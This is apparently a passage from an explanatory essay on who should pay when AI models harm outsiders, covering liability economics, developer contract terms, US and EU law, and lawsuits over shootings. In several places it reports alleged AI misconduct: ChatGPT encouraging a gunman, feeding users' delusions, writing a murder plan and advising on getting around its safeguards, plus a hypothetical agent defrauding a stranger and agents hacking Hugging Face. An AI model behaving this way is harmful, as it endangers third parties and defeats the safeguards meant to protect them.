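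There is little sign that customers asked for the removal. Without it, K3 had sold faster than Moonshot could supply it. Most customers probably lost little, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. Security professionals who wanted help testing their own systems lost more. Moonshot seems most likely to have acted from a mixture of conscience and politics, and it could act on either more easily because ordinary buyers lost little. The case would be stronger evidence of conscience if Moonshot had lost many sales as a result.

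According to Maier, Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As those closed models get better at hacking, the same reasoning would allow Moonshot to release more capable and more dangerous open models. Attackers can also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test, so one developer's restraint does little to protect outsiders unless other developers of open models also hold back.

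## If a buyer's use harms someone, should the buyer or the developer pay?

When conscience gives buyers too little reason to protect strangers, the law can add one by making buyers pay for the harm they do. A shop that must compensate its customers for a data leak will want software that doesn't leak. Buyer's liability to others is the buyer's duty to compensate third parties that its use of the model harms. In the terms used earlier, this liability moves a stranger's loss from *e* into *b*.

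The law could instead make the developer pay. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) worked out when each arrangement is better. They had in mind lawnmowers that fling stones at a neighbour and guns that criminals use, but their model fits any product whose use can hurt someone else.

### The model

Developers compete to sell a product to buyers who are all alike. Five quantities matter:

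- *x* is what the developer spends on safety for each unit it sells. The buyer can see *x* before buying.
- *y* is what the buyer spends on using each unit carefully. The developer cannot see or control *y*.
- π(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a unit injures a third party. More spending by either side lowers it, with diminishing returns.
- *d* is the damage to the third party (no longer the cost of a diagnosis, as in the garage model).
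- *w* is what the buyer owns. A buyer whose *w* is less than *d* is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages.

The developer can always pay, an assumption that may fail in a catastrophe. If the *z*th unit is worth *P*(*z*) to the buyer and the market sells *q* units, social welfare is

*S*(*x*, *y*, *q*) = ∫ [*P*(*z*) − π(*x*, *y*)*d* − *x* − *y*] d*z*, from *z* = 0 to *z* = *q*.

Each unit contributes its value to the buyer minus the expected harm to strangers and the cost of safety and care. Hay and Spier set all other production costs to zero.

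After an injury, the law makes the buyer pay *L*, which cannot exceed *w*, and the developer pay *M*. Competition pushes developers to offer the price *p* and the safety *x* that leave the buyer best off, so the market maximises

∫ [*P*(*z*) − π(*x*, *y*)*L* − *y* − *p*] d*z*, from *z* = 0 to *z* = *q*,

subject to three conditions:

- −(∂π/∂*y*)*L* = 1. The buyer spends on care until another dollar of care saves only a dollar of expected liability.
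- *P*(*q*) = π(*x*, *y*)*L* + *y* + *p*. The buyer keeps buying until the last unit is worth just what it costs, including expected liability.
- *p* ≥ *x* + π(*x*, *y*)*M*. The price covers the developer's safety spending and the damages it expects to pay.

Competition makes the last condition an equality. With that price included, the buyer's total cost per unit is *x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*)(*L* + *M*), while the cost to society is *x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*)*d*. The two are equal when *L* + *M* = *d*, so the buyer's total cost includes the whole harm as long as the buyer and developer together pay for all of it. The split still matters because the buyer's care depends on *L* alone.

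It follows that if the buyer can pay in full, the best rule makes the buyer liable for all of the harm (*L* = *d*) and the developer liable for none (*M* = 0) (Proposition 1). The buyer then takes proper care, pays extra for a product with the right level of safety, and buys the right quantity. Developers don't need to be liable too, because they lose customers if they leave out a safeguard that costs less than it would save buyers in damages.

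### When the buyer can't pay

Suppose a contractor uses an AI agent to plan flights for crop-spraying drones. A bad plan could send weedkiller over a neighbour's vineyard and do 1 million of damage. The developer can add a safeguard for 1,500 a year, and the contractor can have someone check the plans for 300 a year. These invented figures give the yearly chance of an accident:

| | Nobody checks the plans | Someone checks the plans |
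|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1% | 0.6% |
| Safeguard | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Using both costs 1,800 and leaves an expected harm of 2,000. The total cost to society is 3,800, the lowest of any combination. A contractor with 1 million in the bank would therefore use both if it were liable.

Now suppose the contractor owns only 200,000, so it can pay for a fifth of the damage. For this contractor, the safeguard would cut expected liability from 1,200 to 400, a saving of 800, so it won't pay 1,500 for it. Three rules lead to different results:

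| Who pays for the damage | Safeguard? | Check? | Price of the agent | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer, up to 200,000 | No | Yes | 0 | 6,300 |
| The developer, all of it | Yes | No | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| The buyer up to 200,000, then the developer | Yes | Yes | 3,100 | 3,800 |

The last rule is residual developer liability, under which the buyer pays third parties first and the developer pays what the buyer cannot. When buyers have limited assets, this is the best strict-liability rule (one under which what people owe does not depend on how careful they were), according to Hay and Spier's Proposition 2. The developer adds the safeguard because it would otherwise have to charge more to cover damages, and the contractor keeps checking because its own 200,000 is at stake.

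Residual liability also corrects how much people buy. Suppose the agent is worth 2,500 a year to the contractor. If only the buyer is liable, using the agent costs the contractor 1,500, including expected damages. The contractor buys it and gains 1,000, while the neighbours bear expected losses of 4,800 that nobody will repay. Under residual liability, the full cost is 3,800, so the contractor doesn't buy it.

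But no strict-liability rule can make a poor buyer as careful as a rich one. Once the agent had the safeguard, a contractor with only 100,000 would skip the check, because checking would cost it 300 and save it only 200.

A low chance of being caught has much the same effect as having little money. If victims could identify a rich contractor only one time in five, it would expect to pay a fifth of the damage, and so would behave like the contractor with 200,000. For AI, this may matter more than a lack of money, because it can be hard to find out who ran an agent.

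Hay and Spier leave out the cost of lawsuits and assume that victims automatically receive compensation. They accept that making developers pay is worthwhile only if the unpaid damages are large enough to justify the legal expense.

### How honest buyers can end up paying for dangerous ones

Proposition 2 assumes that buyers are equally rich and equally likely to cause harm. When they differ, residual liability can do more damage than it prevents.

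Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. Everyone should buy, because each buyer values the product at more than its production cost plus any harm they cause, and the total gain is $296.02. If only buyers are liable and none of them can pay, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Under residual liability, the developer expects to pay an average of $3 per buyer, so it charges $13. That is one cent more than the product is worth to the harmless buyers, so they don't buy. The price then rises to $310 to cover the one remaining buyer, and the total gain falls to one cent.

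Hay and Spier chose these figures to make the result as bad as possible. If the harmless buyers valued the product at $20, they would pay the extra $3 and still buy it. With a single price, every buyer pays for the average harm. That price is too high if harmful buyers are less sensitive to price than harmless ones, because raising it drives out mainly harmless buyers. If harmful buyers are more sensitive to price, it is a little too low, but residual liability still works better than liability on buyers alone.

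It is hard to say which case describes AI. A criminal gang that expects to steal millions would barely notice a higher subscription fee, whereas a chemistry teacher might cancel. But the attackers whom Britain's cybersecurity agency described often ran cheap open models, which suggests that some would quickly abandon a model that became more expensive. They would then continue their attacks with a model whose developer was not collecting the charge.

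Developers can reduce this distortion by charging risky customers more or turning them away, so that honest customers would pay less for the harm others do. Knowing who customers are and how they use the models would help developers do this. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, requires business customers to help the company verify both.

Differences in buyers' wealth distort the product. Suppose some buyers could pay any damages, others could pay nothing, and the developer cannot tell them apart. The right amount of safety costs 100 and leaves 60 of expected harm when the user is a penniless buyer, who has no reason to be careful. The developer must charge that buyer 160 to cover both. It could sell the same product to a rich buyer for 100, since rich buyers pay their own damages, but then penniless buyers would claim to be rich too.

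A developer can get around this by selling rich buyers a version with 160 worth of safety built in. Penniless buyers gain nothing by switching to it, because it costs the same and they don't care about the extra safety. Rich buyers prefer it to the standard version because it lowers their liability. But the extra 60 of safety might prevent only 25 of harm, wasting 35. Hay and Spier conclude that liability is better left with buyers alone if penniless buyers are rare enough.

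This second distortion is probably smaller in AI, because a developer can read a bank's accounts or ask a start-up for proof of insurance. Much of a developer's safety spending also goes into training one model for all buyers, so this cost does not rise with each sale, whereas in Hay and Spier's analysis it does. But such large fixed costs make perfect competition unlikely, and Hay and Spier warn that residual liability may not lead to the right price without it.

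### Banks, attackers and downloadable models

A bank or a hospital comes fairly close to the buyer in Proposition 1. It has assets, victims can find it, and it can afford to test a model before buying. If the law makes a bank compensate applicants whom its lending software wrongly rejects, the bank has a reason to demand better software. But whether a buyer can pay depends on the size of the harm. A hospital might be able to compensate one misdiagnosed patient but not the victims of an epidemic that its research agent helped to start.

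The case of an anonymous attacker is much closer to Proposition 2. Victims cannot find the attacker, so even a rich one may pay nothing, and the developer would have to pay for almost all the harm. Making the developer pay may work better for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, than for a gun. Hay and Spier would make the buyer pay first partly because manufacturers typically cannot control how people use a product after the sale. A developer that hosts its model can watch for attacks and close accounts, so making it pay could improve how people use the model as well as how it is built.

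Downloadable weights weaken both propositions. A bank that runs a free model on its own computers is still liable and can still choose the safest one available, but it can't pay the developer for more safety through a sale. The case for residual liability is weakened more, because investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used, and users can remove safeguards after downloading. A developer that gives its model away also can't include expected damages in a price, so it could respond only by making the model safer or by not releasing it. Withholding it would be a loss to society if the model did outsiders more good than harm.

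An attack can also involve more than one supplier. Hay and Spier mention the Oklahoma City bomber, who packed fertiliser and diesel fuel into a rented truck and killed 168 people. They ask, but don't answer, whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all have been responsible. An AI attack might similarly combine one company's model, another's agent software and a third's servers.

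### When buyers can't see which model is safer

Proposition 1 assumes that the buyer sees *x*. This is a strong assumption for language models, because their rare failures may never appear in a buyer's own tests. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops it. In the paper's model, a professional such as a doctor or architect asks an AI system whether a risky plan is safe, and the system sometimes makes up its answer. The developer can spend money to make this rarer, but the professional cannot see how much it spent. The professional can also pay to check an answer, which exposes some of the false ones.

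If the professional is liable for harm to others, the developer spends nothing to improve accuracy beyond what freely available technology provides, even though the professional can pay the damages in full. The professional wants a more accurate system but cannot tell whether the developer has built one, so the developer cannot charge more for it. If the professional can observe accuracy, the same rule leads the developer to spend the right amount, much as in Hay and Spier's Proposition 1.

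The earlier safeguard costs 10 and saves the buyer 4 and strangers 50. A selfish buyer who is not liable for strangers' losses will not pay for it, because it is worth only 4 to that buyer. It is worth 54 to a buyer who must repay strangers in full, but even that buyer will not pay extra without some way to tell which models have it. Better information therefore helps strangers once buyers bear strangers' losses.

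Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve accuracy even if nobody can see the improvement. But professionals who use the AI may then check its answers too rarely, because the developer pays for the mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable can be better only when it gets users to do checks that are worth doing. Once the technology is reliable enough, making the developer liable is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

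They also consider making the user liable only if the user failed to check. This leads to more checking than is worthwhile, and users may check superficially just to pass the liability on.

Buyers may also misjudge how careful they will be. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, give the example of a system, such as a self-driving car, that sometimes needs its user to take over. A more autonomous version needs help less often, but its users pay less attention and do more harm when they step in. Its total social cost is still lower, at 39 against 41 for the less autonomous version. In the example, a quarter of users do not foresee their inattention, so they won't pay extra for a system that protects others from it.

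If the developer sells to everyone and users are liable, it earns 11 from the less autonomous version and 7 from the better one. If the developer is liable instead, it loses 1 on the less autonomous version and earns 1 on the better one, so it builds the better one. But it could earn 2 by raising the price and selling only to the users who understand the risk. In this example, developer liability improves the product, but fewer people use it.

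### Which way the contracts run

A developer could overcome buyers' doubts by offering an indemnity, a promise to pay if strangers sue the buyers. This would be expensive for a developer whose model was secretly unsafe. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 pledge to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output may work this way, by committing Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement.

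Developers' standard business terms now commonly include a promise of this kind for intellectual property. For most other harms to outsiders, any indemnity runs the other way. The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), its separate services agreement from May 2025, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover business use of Grok:

| Developer | Covers the customer against claims about | The customer covers the developer against claims about |
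|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual property | Use that breaks the agreement, the customer's own applications, and the customer's content |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property | The customer's inputs, and use that breaks Anthropic's rules |
| SpaceXSI | Intellectual property | Unauthorised use, products built on the service, and breaches of privacy or other laws through the customer's use of its output |

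According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a newer version of OpenAI's agreement, dated January 2026, keeps the promise on intellectual property, and Google Cloud's terms split responsibility in a similar way. Large customers may negotiate better terms than these standard ones.

Suppose a business builds a photo app on Grok and its users make sexual images of a stranger. If the stranger sues SpaceXSI, the business has to cover the claim. Dean Ball's proposal would reverse this usual arrangement, in which the buyer covers the developer. Under it, a developer might give a florist generous cover for harm to bystanders.

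A buyer that pays a victim can recover little from the developer. All three companies generally limit what they owe a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months. The limit doesn't cover indemnities or, at OpenAI and SpaceXSI, cases such as gross negligence. All three also exclude most indirect losses. A shop that spends 5,000 a year on a model and pays its customers 1 million after a leak could usually recover at most 5,000.

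Copyright may be the exception because buyers expected copyright owners to sue them. Buyers could not inspect the training data, so they had good reason to ask for protection. If this explanation is right, buyers might demand similar protection against other harms once they expected to pay for those harms.

In Hay and Spier's model, an indemnity between a developer and a buyer who can pay does not change the product's safety, because together they still bear the whole loss and the buyer can see how safe the product is. If the buyer has no money, its indemnity is worthless, and the developer still has to pay whatever the victim can legally claim from it.

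The indemnity does the most harm when the buyer can pay but cannot judge the model's safety. Even if lawmakers made developers liable to outsiders, a developer could pass the cost to such a buyer and would have little reason to spend on safety that nobody can see. Anthropic's terms allow less of this than the other two, because they do not automatically make the customer cover every claim about a product it builds. If a model harms an outsider during permitted use, and the claim is unrelated to the customer's inputs, neither company has promised to cover the other, and the loss stays with whichever the law holds responsible.

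## Can injured outsiders make a developer pay under present law?

The limits in a developer's terms do not bind an outsider who never agreed to them. In the United States, the outsider's usual claim is negligence, a tort, or civil wrong, for which people can sue even someone they have never dealt with. State courts built most of this law case by case, long before AI. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

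### What a stranger has to prove

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must establish four things:

- Duty: the law required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
- Compensable harm: the loss is of a kind that the law repays.

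In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described breach of duty as leaving out a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Courts do not always reason this way, but the formula shows what negligence law could add to the market. In the earlier example, selfish buyers won't pay for a safeguard that costs 10 and saves them 4. Because it also saves strangers 50, a developer that leaves it out breaches its duty to those strangers under Hand's formula. Negligence compares the safeguard's cost, *k*, with the combined savings to buyers and strangers, *b* + *e*, because the developer owes a duty to everyone it could foresee injuring.

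For this to change a developer's behaviour, strangers have to be able to win, and AI makes each of the four steps harder.

### When a user commits the crime

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. But courts make exceptions, especially for ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. By contrast, Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. By this reasoning, a developer is more likely to owe outsiders a duty of care for a model that can design a pathogen than for one that teaches programming.

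A user's crime does not automatically excuse the developer. Under a long-standing rule, if the defendant's conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime does not prevent liability. A developer that carelessly left out a filter on weapons instructions could not avoid liability just by blaming the person who built the weapon.

A plaintiff's chances also depend on whether the complaint is about what the model did or what the company failed to do. American law generally does not require people to warn the intended victims of someone else's crime. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone. A chatbot company has no clinical relationship with its users, but it holds their conversations, and some users confide in a chatbot much as they would in a therapist. Plaintiffs probably have a better chance if they can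 show that the model's answers helped the attacker, because the company's product then added to the danger.

Whether an attack was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court defines the event. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will plan violence, but it usually cannot tell which ones. Almost every attack is foreseeable if the general risk is enough, but hardly any are if the developer must have had reason to suspect the particular user, unless its staff or software had already noticed something.

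Causation is difficult to prove because the attacker may have had alternatives, such as a search engine that might have given the same advice or a rival's model that might have written the same malicious code. Courts are sometimes lenient about proof of causation when the breach is clear. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 case in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still made the defendant pay full damages.

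### Losses that the law does not repay

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. If someone loses only money, courts usually refuse compensation unless that person had a special relationship with the defendant. In *Ultramares* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit, because the accountants had prepared it for someone else.

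Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to keep the business profitable, and the agent decides to defraud a stranger. A human employee who did this would be liable for fraud, but the agent is not a legal person, and its developer did not intend the fraud. If the developer tested the agent carelessly, it has only caused a financial loss through negligence, and the stranger ordinarily cannot recover that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan compares the agent to a stock trader's escaped parrot that repeats share tips. People who lose money by following the parrot's advice cannot sue its owner, and under existing doctrine the agent's developer is in the same position.

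The rule makes some economic sense, because many purely financial losses, such as a rival's lost sale, do not belong in *e*. But it also blocks claims by people whom an agent has cheated, whose losses are not a normal effect of competition. In the software example, the shop's customers would face the same obstacle if thieves used their leaked details to steal from them, unless a data-protection law gave them a separate claim.

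Courts generally allow negligence claims for emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as when the defendant put the plaintiff in physical danger or the plaintiff saw a close relative killed. A woman whose photograph Grok edited to make her look undressed was in neither situation, so she would probably need another kind of claim, such as invasion of privacy.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. The duty would cover fraud by an agent without making developers liable for every financial or emotional loss, such as the grief some users felt when OpenAI withdrew an old model.

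He also proposes a rule to make breach easier to prove. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill someone, a jury could infer without expert testimony that the developer was careless. This would help because independent experts are scarce. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the outside organisations that test models, and these organisations depend on the developers for access. Both ideas extend existing doctrines, but a plaintiff can't count on a court to adopt them.

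### Why not call the model a defective product?

Under products liability law, the seller of a defective product must pay for injuries the product causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Injured bystanders can sue under this law too, and in California they have been able to since 1969. Whether it covers AI is unsettled, because states have not agreed on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenage user's suicide. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle, so the ruling is only one trial judge's view.

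Even if other courts follow it, products liability applies only to products sold or distributed commercially. It would probably not cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI was using those agents internally. It also would not cover a dangerous model stolen from a developer's servers. Negligence law can cover both cases.

Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that products liability developed to protect consumers. Under one common test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing, which Hay and Spier use as an example, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in 1998, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

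The farmer had no complaint about the fertiliser, and the people in the building had no expectations about it. The test judges quality by what the buyer needs, so it has the same gap as the payoff table in the credence-goods model. Under this test, an image generator that makes nude images of strangers on request could count as sound, because it does what the user expected.

Many states use a different test, which asks whether the risks of a design outweigh its benefits. That test can count risks to strangers, although Ramakrishnan warns that judges' ideas about consumers sometimes influence it too. The test also focuses the jury on the product's design, but the mistake may lie elsewhere. A developer might have designed its model well but tested it too briefly, or its staff might have overlooked a user who was plainly planning an attack.

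Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of products liability for AI, replies that plaintiffs can use a developer's choices about testing and training data as evidence in a products claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the jury may still misjudge how much those choices matter. He is open to adding products liability to negligence, particularly for outrageous behaviour by a model, but not to replacing negligence with it.

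### Should a careful developer have to pay?

Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its model caused no matter how careful the developer had been. One of his reasons is that a negligence court looks for a specific precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe, the court may find that the developer omitted no precaution, even though the mistake was to release the model at all.

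Strict liability also corrects prices that are too low under negligence. In the earlier example, a subscription harms strangers in a way that no safeguard can prevent. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution is not negligent, so it doesn't have to pay for that harm, and the price stays at 5. Under strict liability it does have to pay, and the price rises to the full cost of 8.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do to strangers but does not reward them for the good. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a tool that finds security flaws. The tool is worth 1 to the programmer, who pays that much for it. It also saves strangers 6 by preventing break-ins, but because criminals sometimes make the same request, answering causes strangers 4 in harm on average. Society gains 3 if the model answers.

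Weil's solution, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is for governments to subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit others. Whether this works depends on how they pay the subsidy:

| Rule | Developer's gain from answering | Does the model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 1, since answering is reasonable and the developer owes nothing | Yes |
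| Strict liability | 1 − 4 = −3 | No |
| Strict liability and a general grant to the developer | −3, since the grant is the same either way | No |
| Strict liability and a subsidy of 6 for each such answer | 1 − 4 + 6 = 3 | Yes |

Only the last subsidy changes what the model does. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a detailed scheme for a technology with so many uses, or that legislators will create one soon. He thinks that until they do, courts should not impose strict liability on activities that greatly benefit outsiders.

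This is a good objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but courts need much of the same information to apply negligence. If the tool saved strangers only 2, society would lose 1 each time the model provided it. Strict liability would still stop the model from answering, which would be the right result in this case. Under negligence, the result would depend on whether a judge or jury could tell a benefit of 2 from a benefit of 6. Courts do have one advantage over a subsidy office, because they need to examine only the cases that ended in harm.

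A compromise would apply strict liability only to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. American law already has a category of "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting, but AI fits it badly. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The most recent restatement of the law, an influential summary by legal scholars, also excludes activities in common use, so an ability could stop qualifying once enough developers offered it.

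A legislature could ignore these precedents, but it would still have to decide which abilities strict liability should cover. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify. A system that finds flaws in complicated code is harder to classify because defenders also need that ability. Ramakrishnan argues that anyone drawing this line would have to weigh risks against benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases. The case for strict liability therefore seems strongest for abilities that few honest users need.

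### The Florida State and Adams cases

Several suits will test how far injured outsiders can hold a developer liable. The account below is mostly allegation, because the reported decisions so far concern procedure, not whether OpenAI is liable.

In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and one suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A ruling on foreseeability and duty could affect many later cases.

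OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the reply of a woman whose husband died in the attack. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, brought another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

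Florida's own case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, rests on consumer-protection law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state can bring such a case without proving that OpenAI owed a duty to each victim, but a win for the state would not necessarily compensate the victims.

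In August 2025, Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut. He had been using ChatGPT, and she was the third party. First County Bank, which represents her estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 11 December 2025. The complaint alleges that the chatbot confirmed her son's delusion that she was conspiring against him. It also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought forward the release of the model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that Microsoft approved the release knowing this.

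If the bank can prove these claims about testing, they would be direct evidence of breach. Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff in a case like this should be able to reach a jury with evidence of the model's behaviour alone. He cites the complaint but no ruling on it. A more recent suit makes a similar claim about a North Carolina woman. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him.

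### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

More of the facts are public in the Tumbler Ridge cases. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother in this small British Columbia town. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but that she opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

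Victims and families allege that this failure was negligent. Witnesses filed 30 more suits around the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued too. Under American law, witnesses who escaped physical injury may find it harder than bereaved families to recover damages, although those who were in the line of fire have a better claim.

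OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions about the province's policing, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs chose California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If OpenAI wins this argument, the victims could still sue in Canada, so the decision would not settle whether OpenAI was negligent.

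On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the release date as 8 December and says that conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. It mentions no ruling on the motions to dismiss. *Mother Jones* has already reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the killer had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If the released conversations confirm this, the plaintiffs will be able to complain about what the model did as well as OpenAI's failure to warn.

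The ban gives these plaintiffs evidence that OpenAI had noticed this particular user, which those in Florida may lack. It doesn't prove that anyone at the company could have foreseen a shooting. But it does show that negligence law can put a company at a disadvantage for checking its users' conversations, because a company that never checked would have had no ban to explain. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models, and sees this as a reason for rules that require them to investigate.

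### A suit before the harm happens

Most of these plaintiffs want compensation for a past injury. On 12 November 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits instead sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

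If it succeeded, this suit would protect outsiders from harms too large for anyone to compensate. But California's unfair-competition law generally lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A small risk of a future catastrophe is not obviously such a loss. The judge would also have to decide, based on forecasts, whether to stop a whole industry's research, and most judges would probably prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

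### Who can claim in Europe

The European Union has chosen products liability, and its revised Product Liability Directive states that software, including AI, is a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Models on the market by then stay under rules from 1985 unless a later change is big enough to make them count as new.

Any individual harmed by a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought or used it, but companies cannot. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, which should suit bystanders better than the test in the fertiliser case, which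 relied on the farmer's expectations.

It also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a developer to disclose documents, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Developers cannot use a contract to escape this liability, and a company whose model is a defective component of another company's product can be liable alongside that product's maker.

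The directive limits the kinds of loss that it covers:

| What the outsider suffers | American negligence law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Covered | Covered |
| Psychological harm alone | Only in narrow cases | Covered if it is a medically recognised injury |
| Damaged property | Covered | Covered, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Courts differ | Covered, unless the owner uses it for work |
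| Money lost without any injury or damage | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Loss of privacy | Usually needs another kind of claim | Not covered |

The neighbour whose commercial vineyard the drones sprayed with weedkiller could sue for negligence in America, but could not recover anything for the vines under the directive. The online shop's customers could not recover anything for a data leak under the directive either, because the thieves copied their data without destroying it. They would have to claim under Europe's data-protection law instead.

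Liability for deliberate misuse is harder to predict. If a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage, the developer's liability to the victim is not reduced. This helps the victim when a hacker exploits a flaw in an AI product to destroy their files. But a shooting victim would first have to show that the chatbot that helped the gunman was defective, and the directive gives little guidance on how well a product must resist criminal misuse. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so people harmed by an AI model released this way may find that nobody is liable.

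The European Commission proposed a second directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI for negligence and similar wrongs, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims that the revised directive does not cover therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Bills that would change the answer

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would take away some of the rights outsiders now have. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for an incident that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would extend to cases in which a model helped someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

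To qualify for the bill's protection from liability, a developer would need to have published a safety plan and not to have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no way to enforce the plan. A developer whose carelessness led to 99 deaths could owe damages for all of them, but at the threshold of 100 deaths it would owe nothing unless it had been at least reckless. Buyers' demand for safeguards against catastrophe is already weak, and the bill would also remove the pressure from negligence law.

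OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This liability rule would therefore do little for adult bystanders, though it would not affect their existing claims.

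Weil told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, so he is not a neutral observer. But other experts also thought the bill was weak, and in April 2026 they expected it to fail.

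Some officials want AI companies to face more liability. California already bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. Florida's attorney general wants technology companies to pay heavy fines and compensate victims when their chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

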